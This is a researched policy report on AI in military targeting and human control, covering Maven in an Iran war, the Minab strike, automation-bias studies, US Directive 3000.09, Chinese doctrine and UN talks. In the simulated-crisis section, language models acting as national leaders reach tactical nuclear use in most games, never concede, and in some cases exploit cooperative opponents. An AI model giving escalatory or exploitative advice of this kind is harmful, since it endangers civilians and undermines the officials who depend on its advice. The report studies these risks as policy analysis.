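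At 500 targets a day, the three officers in the example would have about three and a half minutes for each. The real staffs were presumably much larger, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. The count also leaves out targets that officers reviewed and rejected, so the pace does not show how long anyone spent on a target. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Rudaw, a Kurdish outlet, reported second-hand that Maven can process 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before it included language models. At that rate, the three officers would have about 22 seconds for each.

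Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Air Force Times. This saves time, but a hurried officer may judge the software's proposal using only the software's own argument for it. Some experts told Tech Brew that human oversight was becoming a rubber stamp.

The most serious known error came on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime; other counts range from 150 to 175. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September.

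The role of AI at Minab is in dispute. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. But the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect a school unless they compared older and newer images. The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

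These accounts can be reconciled, since software could have proposed the site from old data and a person could have approved it from the same data. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief is not a published finding, but if he is right, the strike met Bessent's standard of involvement. The start of the war also met that standard, since Trump ordered it himself.

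US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may well help, because a program that compared every target with a public map might have flagged the school, and fatigue would not affect its checks, even after a thousand targets.

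Israel's use of the Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza raised the same question earlier. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Israel's military disputed the account. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the important human decision was how much uncertainty to accept, which commanders made before officers reviewed any individual target.

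There is less evidence from other wars. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the United States introduced early versions of Maven there, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the software may not have caused the rise. Ukraine announced in 2025 that its forces at every level of command were using Delta, a system that combines battlefield data and recommends actions. China has no comparable public record because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979.

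### Whether people correct machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. A human check works only if the person mostly avoids both errors.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and answer. In most rounds the person then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as well tested.

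People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore be riskier than none, though switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. The participants were also members of the public looking at pictures on a screen.

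Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed it to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages appear to include rounds where the AI was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and about 18 per cent for the public.

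By the paper's measure, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Judging by the counts, this figure seems to include rounds where a person's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Training plausibly explains the cadets' encouraging results, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers, did better in practice rounds, and were tested three years after the public. More importantly, everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer going through a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first, which probably makes deference more likely. Better software may not solve this, since earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more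 errors of this kind with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy.

The Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A person made that decision, and the shot killed both men on board. Ten days later another battery mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both machine and human failures, including an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

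In the *Vincennes* disaster of 1988, by contrast, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it under extreme stress, according to Kahn and colleagues. The US Navy's inquiry likewise found that the system had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. A rule that gives people the last word would not have protected the airliner, and it would have protected the Tornado only if the crew that fired on it had been sceptical of their system.

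### Language models in simulated crises

If people often accept a machine's advice, it matters what the machine advises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

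On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push the action one to three steps higher. The opponent saw only the resulting action, with no indication that it was accidental.

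At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In one of the three cases in the last column, Gemini chose full nuclear war. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower option and the accident rule escalated it to full nuclear war. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

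Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. A government that tested such a model only in scenarios without deadlines could wrongly conclude that it was cautious. The time pressure of a real crisis could make the model's advice more aggressive while leaving the person reading it less time to question it.

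These percentages are not forecasts. Payne ran only 21 games, had no human players for comparison, and built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The game also rewarded aggression by giving territory to whichever side escalated further, and Payne modelled the leaders on Cold War figures, one of them a dramatic risk-taker. Newer models have replaced the three language models in the study. Payne adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

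Other studies give some support to the general finding. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios, and Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary of the second study, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros studied about 32,000 decisions in repeated games where players could cooperate or betray each other. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them. The advice a headquarters gets in a crisis may therefore depend heavily on which company's model it has bought.

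### Whether a human makes accidental war less likely

The main argument for a rule like Bessent's is that it would make an accidental war less likely. It rests on four premises:

1. An AI system will sometimes call for an attack that its own government would not want if it knew the facts.
2. A person who has to approve the attack will notice some of these mistakes.
3. That person will have the time and authority to stop the attack.
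4. People will not add more mistakes than they remove.

Involving a person reduces the risk of a mistaken attack only if the person prevents more such attacks than they cause. Let *e* be the chance, in a given crisis, that the system wrongly calls for an attack, *c* the share of those errors that a person catches and stops, and *h* the chance that the person starts a mistaken attack that the system would not have started. The risk is *e* without the person and *e*(1 − *c*) + *h* with the person, which is lower only if *ec* is greater than *h*. If the system errs in one crisis in 100 and people catch half of its errors, they reduce the risk as long as they cause fewer than one mistaken attack in 200 crises.

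The false Soviet missile warning of 1983 leaves little doubt that *e* is above zero. Nobody has a good estimate of its size, and Payne's simulations do not provide one.

An officer who trusts the system, or is tired, may approve almost anything and so miss its mistakes. Training can reduce this risk if the West Point results carry over to real operations. A headquarters could also require officers to record their own assessment before they see the machine's. But neither measure helps much when the person and the machine rely on the same bad data, as seems to have happened at Minab. A useful human check needs a basis for judgment that does not come from the system. Stanislav Petrov had one in 1983, when he doubted the missile warning partly because he thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

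Another objection to requiring human involvement is speed. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed in Iran, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. On this view, a side that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. The objection is strong for missile defence but much weaker for the decision to begin a major operation, which is seldom so rushed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The hard case is a warning of incoming nuclear missiles, because time is short and a mistake would be worst.

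Some governments may not want a person to be able to stop an attack. Payne reports that survey experiments published by Schwartz and Horowitz in 2025 found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. An adversary is less likely to suspect a bluff if the leader cannot back down. But nobody could then stop an attack triggered by a false alarm, so any gain in deterrence comes with a higher risk of accidental war.

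People also make terrible mistakes with little help from AI. Lawfare compares Minab to an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and to another American strike in 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A defender of human checks can answer that people in different units tend to make different mistakes, whereas one software fault can recur in every headquarters that uses the program. This difference matters more for war between the United States and China than for a single strike, because many simultaneous errors would look like a deliberate attack.

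A better answer is to give the person only a veto. If an attack needs both the system's recommendation and a person's approval, the person cannot start one alone, so *h* falls to zero and any mistake the person catches is a net gain. But no president would accept needing a system's recommendation to use force, and Bessent's rule doesn't require one, so people could still start a war even if every system recommended against it.

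## What US and Chinese military policy already says

Neither military would have to change its published policy to comply with the Shenzhen understanding if "involved" only means that a person orders an operation or sends out a weapon. If it means that a person has to take part in every decision to attack, the Pentagon would have to give up weapons that its rules allow, and China's forces would have to accept a limit that no Chinese official is known to have proposed.

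### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the January 2023 version was the first major update. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" at a briefing reported by Breaking Defense.

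The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile fired at a particular column of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model it finds is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group. The Harpy is autonomous by this definition.

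The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses this because a number of news reports had got it wrong.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that this standard does not require a human in the loop, as long as a person has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from 2012 without resolving its ambiguity. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for some flexibility, since the right amount of judgment differs between a gun defending a ship and a drone over a city. But the standard is so loose that it's hard to say what would count as too little judgment.

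The directive is stricter than Bessent's launch rule in one respect. Under the launch rule, a single approval could last for a whole campaign. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum period or area, so it still allows a long search over a large area if the commander intends one.

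The directive also leaves out much of what Bessent might have meant by military decisions. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The Maven Smart System appears to fall outside it because it is not a weapon.

### Reviews and exemptions

Senior officials must approve most new US autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Substantial changes to the weapon's software, mission, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

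Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that searches a valley for mobile missile launchers of one type and destroys any it finds. The drone is autonomous because it selects its own targets, and it is for attack rather than defence, so the Air Force needs both approvals. The reviewers check, among other things, that the drone will stay within the area and time its operators intend, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have examined it. If they approve, a commander may send the drone out, and nobody has to approve each launcher it hits. Using the drone this way would satisfy Bessent's launch rule but break his decision rule.

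Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- systems under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- systems under an operator's supervision that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

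The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at objects, such as incoming missiles or drones, rather than at people. A Phalanx gun on a crewed warship would normally qualify.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate requirement for appropriate human judgment, so a weapon that skipped the review would still have to meet that standard, but the usual senior officials would not check that it did.

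Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. The review procedure is public and fairly detailed, but there is almost no public information about which weapons have passed or failed it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the policy every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version is known to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have adopted new rules without publishing them.

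According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of the memorandum, one aim of the update is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. This is close to Bessent's launch rule, since a weapon that began a major operation without orders would be acting outside the chain of command. That aim would not require a person to approve each target.

Several proposals for the new version of the directive concern software that helps people choose targets. CSIS recommends treating the whole process, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in an interview for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous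 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Congress had not finished the annual defence bill by early December.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) preferred a more modest update. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried about what the Pentagon might remove. In a letter to the department, he asked whether the office that develops its autonomous forces had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). He also asked, as Vincent (2026) reported that June, how the new text would guard against the risks of AI-generated targeting recommendations.

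The revision gives the Pentagon an obvious place to put the Shenzhen understanding into practice. If the new directive required a person to take part in any major operation, that would show that someone had passed on the presidents' words as an instruction. A looser standard of human judgment would suggest that no one had.

### The AI strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force, as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The strategy set up several fast-moving projects, including Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably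 do what people intend.

The strategy also changed the Pentagon's terms for buying AI, so that companies would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association thought this implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so such a clause lets the Pentagon use a company's model in them if department policy allows it.

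Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

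Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that a company's restrictions could shut down a model during an operation, and it did not want a supplier deciding what a lawful military mission could include.

The courts have split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic, each made under a different law. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic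 Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). No decision on that request is publicly known.

On the day Anthropic refused, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". The dispute is therefore not proof that the Pentagon wants such weapons. Bessent used very similar wording nine months later, so American officials could have offered Xi this principle in November without thinking they were giving anything up.

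But the Pentagon would not let Anthropic keep a contractual limit on the same subject. A spokesman can describe only what the department wants now, and a later secretary could change that. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The terms OpenAI published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The strength of that limit depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

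### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wanted it to speed up the use of drones and robots across all the services. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up under Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader.

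Vincent reports that the memo of 30 November required the team to send instructions to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month, and give Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new combatant command normally needs legislation. If Congress does not pass any, the memo's signatories expect Hegseth to delegate his existing powers.

According to quoted passages from the memo, the approved mission is to quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Nothing in those passages concerns human approval or the Shenzhen meeting eleven days earlier. This omission is only weak evidence that the understanding has had no effect, because a one-page schedule is unlikely to contain rules on the use of force. The stated emphasis on large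 numbers still matters because a person can closely supervise a few drones but not several thousand.

### Human command in Chinese military writing

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect a shift to what PLA writers call "intelligentised" warfare. These writers describe armies as having first mechanised, with tanks and aircraft, and then "informationised", with networks and precise sensors. In the next stage, they expect AI to speed up the whole process of finding targets, planning and attacking, and large numbers of uncrewed systems to do much of the fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

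PLA writers usually reserve the main decisions for human commanders and have machines process information, suggest plans and carry out tasks. But some expect the human role to shrink. Chen Hanghui, of a PLA army college, wrote about a battlefield "singularity," the point at which people can no longer keep up with the speed of combat. Beyond that point, a commander might still set an operation's aims and limits but could not approve each attack.

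The Communist Party has political reasons both to limit and to expand the PLA's use of AI in command decisions. It insists on absolute command of the armed forces, which a machine that could start a war without the Party's approval would undermine. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National Defence University described a virtual commander for simulated joint operations, but its use was confined to the laboratory. Party leaders have also complained for years that some officers cannot assess a situation or make operational decisions. Their distrust of officers' judgment gives them a reason to provide officers with software, and perhaps to punish those who overrule it.

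In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that specialists writing in Chinese defence journals worried about unreliable AI, poor data and vulnerable networks. These worries give the PLA a practical reason to keep people involved, apart from any agreement with Washington, but they may fade as the systems improve.

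The Chinese government's diplomatic papers are more cautious than much of this military writing. In a position paper of December 2021, China urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It called for necessary "human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, with humans ultimately responsible. Interaction is a weak requirement, because a person could satisfy it by testing the weapon, switching it on and reading its reports. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 discusses military AI alongside outer space and cyberspace, and also urges major countries to show restraint.

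These papers set out what China thinks governments should do. They are not orders to Chinese officers, who would need more specific rules about who may authorise what. If the PLA has such rules, it has not published them.

### China's five conditions

China's most exact statement about autonomous weapons is a definition that it gave the UN talks in April 2018. It listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

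1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

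In 2022 China used the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It presented the five items as basic characteristics that such weapons should have, so a weapon appears to need all five to count as unacceptable. China also said the list was not exhaustive, but adding a sixth condition would narrow the category further.

| System | Lethal | No human throughout | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
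|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple landmine, once laid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harpy, once in the air | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Phalanx on automatic | Yes | No, a sailor supervises | No | No | No |
| Armed drone swarm with a recall signal | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Unclear |

The landmine comes closest of these to meeting China's definition, although it has no computer. To satisfy all five conditions, a country would have to build a weapon that improves itself unpredictably, attacks regardless of target and has no off switch. Few commanders would want one, since it might kill their own troops. The law of armed conflict already forbids what the fourth condition describes, because attacks must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. A government could therefore support a ban on weapons that meet that definition and give up almost nothing.

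China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would leave it free to develop them. This may explain why the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists China separately from the countries that support a ban and those that oppose one.

China's 2022 paper is more demanding about "acceptable" weapons. They may be highly autonomous, but people must always keep them under control, be able to suspend them at any time, and use them in line with the law of armed conflict. This suggests that, for weapons, a person on the loop, who can stop the system but need not approve each attack, would satisfy Xi's "always under human control".

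China's 2022 paper leaves a large gap between its "acceptable" and "unacceptable" categories. The Harpy is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it in flight, but it is not unacceptable either, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Many ordinary homing missiles also fall into this gap. China has a similar drone to the Harpy, the ASN-301, and it isn't publicly clear whether an operator can call one off. Jamming also makes classification difficult, because it may prevent a drone from receiving a recall signal.

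### Chinese swarms and command software

Chinese purchasing records show wide interest in military AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou of CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Many of the suppliers were fairly young companies outside the traditional state arms industry. A 2026 CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, used thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same years. The PLA wanted AI for decision support, sensing and targeting, among other things, so its ambitions largely overlap with the Pentagon's.

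Reuters reported in October 2025, based on several hundred research papers, patents and procurement records, that Chinese institutions were using DeepSeek's AI models in military research. Engineers at Beihang University, for instance, had filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Researchers in Xi'an reported that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, against 48 hours for a conventional planning team. No commander could check the assessments at that speed, so a person would be left to choose the questions and accept or reject a summary.

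China has already built some of the swarm hardware. The Jiutian, a large drone designed to carry and release many smaller ones, first flew in December 2025. In January 2026 state television reported on a system with which one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones as they divided tasks among themselves. Looking at each drone for three seconds would take the soldier about ten minutes. The soldier could recall the swarm, which would count as control in the Chinese sense, but could not meaningfully take part in 200 separate decisions to attack.

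None of this shows how the PLA would fight. Reuters could not confirm that all the products it described existed, and a patent can protect an idea that never works. State television has reasons to make a demonstration look impressive. A contract may be for a prototype that the army later abandons.

### The two policies compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once activated, with or without an override | For "unacceptable" weapons, all five conditions, including that nobody can stop the weapon |
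| Required human role | "Appropriate levels" of judgment, which may come before the weapon selects a target | "Human control", including the ability to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time |
| Approval | Two senior reviews for most new autonomous weapons | No published procedure |
| Exceptions | Some defensive and non-lethal systems; urgent waivers; cyber and mines are outside the policy | None published; weapons that meet only some of the five conditions escape the "unacceptable" category |
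| Published evidence of practice | Accounts of AI-assisted targeting in recent wars; no list of reviewed weapons | Patents, contracts, exercises and displays; no comparable record of combat use |

The American definition is much broader than China's. The Pentagon uses it to decide which weapons need a review, while China uses its own to describe weapons the world should not accept, so comparing the two directly makes China look more permissive than it may be. China's requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is, on paper, stricter than the American standard, which lets a commander release a weapon that nobody can call back.

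The two countries differ mainly in how much outsiders can check. American officials are bound by a public text, and journalists, courts and senators can ask whether they followed it. The Pentagon still withholds a good deal. It maintains, according to NOTUS, that a human operator "has always been in the loop". If that statement covers every weapon, it is hard to reconcile with a Phalanx in automatic mode.

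Open sources do not show who in China can authorise an autonomous attack, what tests a weapon must pass, or whether officers may reject a system's advice without penalty. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much human control the PLA requires, or whether it already follows Bessent's rule.

### Whether the understanding adds anything

The argument that the understanding only restates existing policy is strongest for the launch rule. American forces begin major operations on orders from the president or the secretary of defense, who work through human commanders. Xi chairs the body that commands the PLA, and the Party is very unlikely to let software share that power. In February, Parnell had already disclaimed weapons without human involvement, and in March and September China's Defence Ministry called for human control of weapons. Officials on both sides could therefore have concluded that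 Bessent's words required no changes.

Bessent's description covers more than either country's policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves out cyber operations and planning software, and China's five conditions exclude nearly every existing weapon. Bessent spoke of military decisions and actions without any of these exceptions. Taken seriously, his words would require a person to be involved in a major cyberattack, which the directive does not.

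Bessent said that humans should "always be involved" in decisions that SI makes. But "appropriate levels" allows the Pentagon to require less human judgment at the moment of attack in some cases than in others. If "always" means in each decision, the US would have to drop its exemptions for missile defence. China would also have to change its position, since having the power to suspend a swarm is different from taking part in its choices.

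American lawyers could avoid this by counting the decision to deploy a weapon as involvement in everything the weapon does later, though "always" would then add nothing. The Congressional Research Service already describes human judgment in roughly this way. This interpretation is convenient, but it also fits how both militaries operate much better than the strict one does.

"Always" could also mean permanently. The Pentagon can change its directive at any time and now has to reconsider it every year, and China can revise its position papers just as freely. A promise between two presidents that humans will always take part would at least make it awkward for either government to drop the principle when the technology improves. This is the most plausible way the understanding goes further than existing policy, although the promise is unwritten.

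The launch rule probably requires no change from either military today. The decision rule, read strictly, would require large changes from the United States and probably from China, and there is no sign that either has started. The autonomy rule would require something in between, depending on what "major" means. The revised Directive 3000.09 should provide the first good evidence of which rule, if any, the Pentagon thinks it has to follow. The PLA has no public document of that kind.

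## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, diplomats in Geneva were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Hours after Bessent's interview, they settled for two more years of drafting, because Russia and the United States opposed committing to binding rules. The text they will work from is already more detailed than the Shenzhen understanding, though it covers fewer kinds of military AI.

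### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980. The convention is a framework for separate protocols, each with rules on one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. There are five protocols so far, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia.

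The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the newest protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, dates from 2003. The consensus rule has a purpose, since a treaty that the leading military powers refused to join would not restrict most of the advanced weapons it addressed. But it also means a large majority can achieve very little.

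CCW states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their previous review conference, in December 2021, they agreed to keep talking but not to start negotiations, as Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The word "instrument" can mean either a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines.

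### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the others. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) says most supporters want to ban systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

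Under the ICRC's scheme, a commander could probably still use a Harpy against enemy radars, within limits on where and how long it searched. A drone that targeted soldiers by their body heat would be illegal no matter how accurate it was.

China also divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, but under its 2018 definition almost none are unacceptable. Two governments can therefore support this division and still disagree about where nearly every real weapon belongs. The United States argues that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

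### What the November conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with several rival plans. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed two years. In a paper dated 4 November, the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text. The table draws on Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons"), a report based on the conference papers.

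| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 review conference | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

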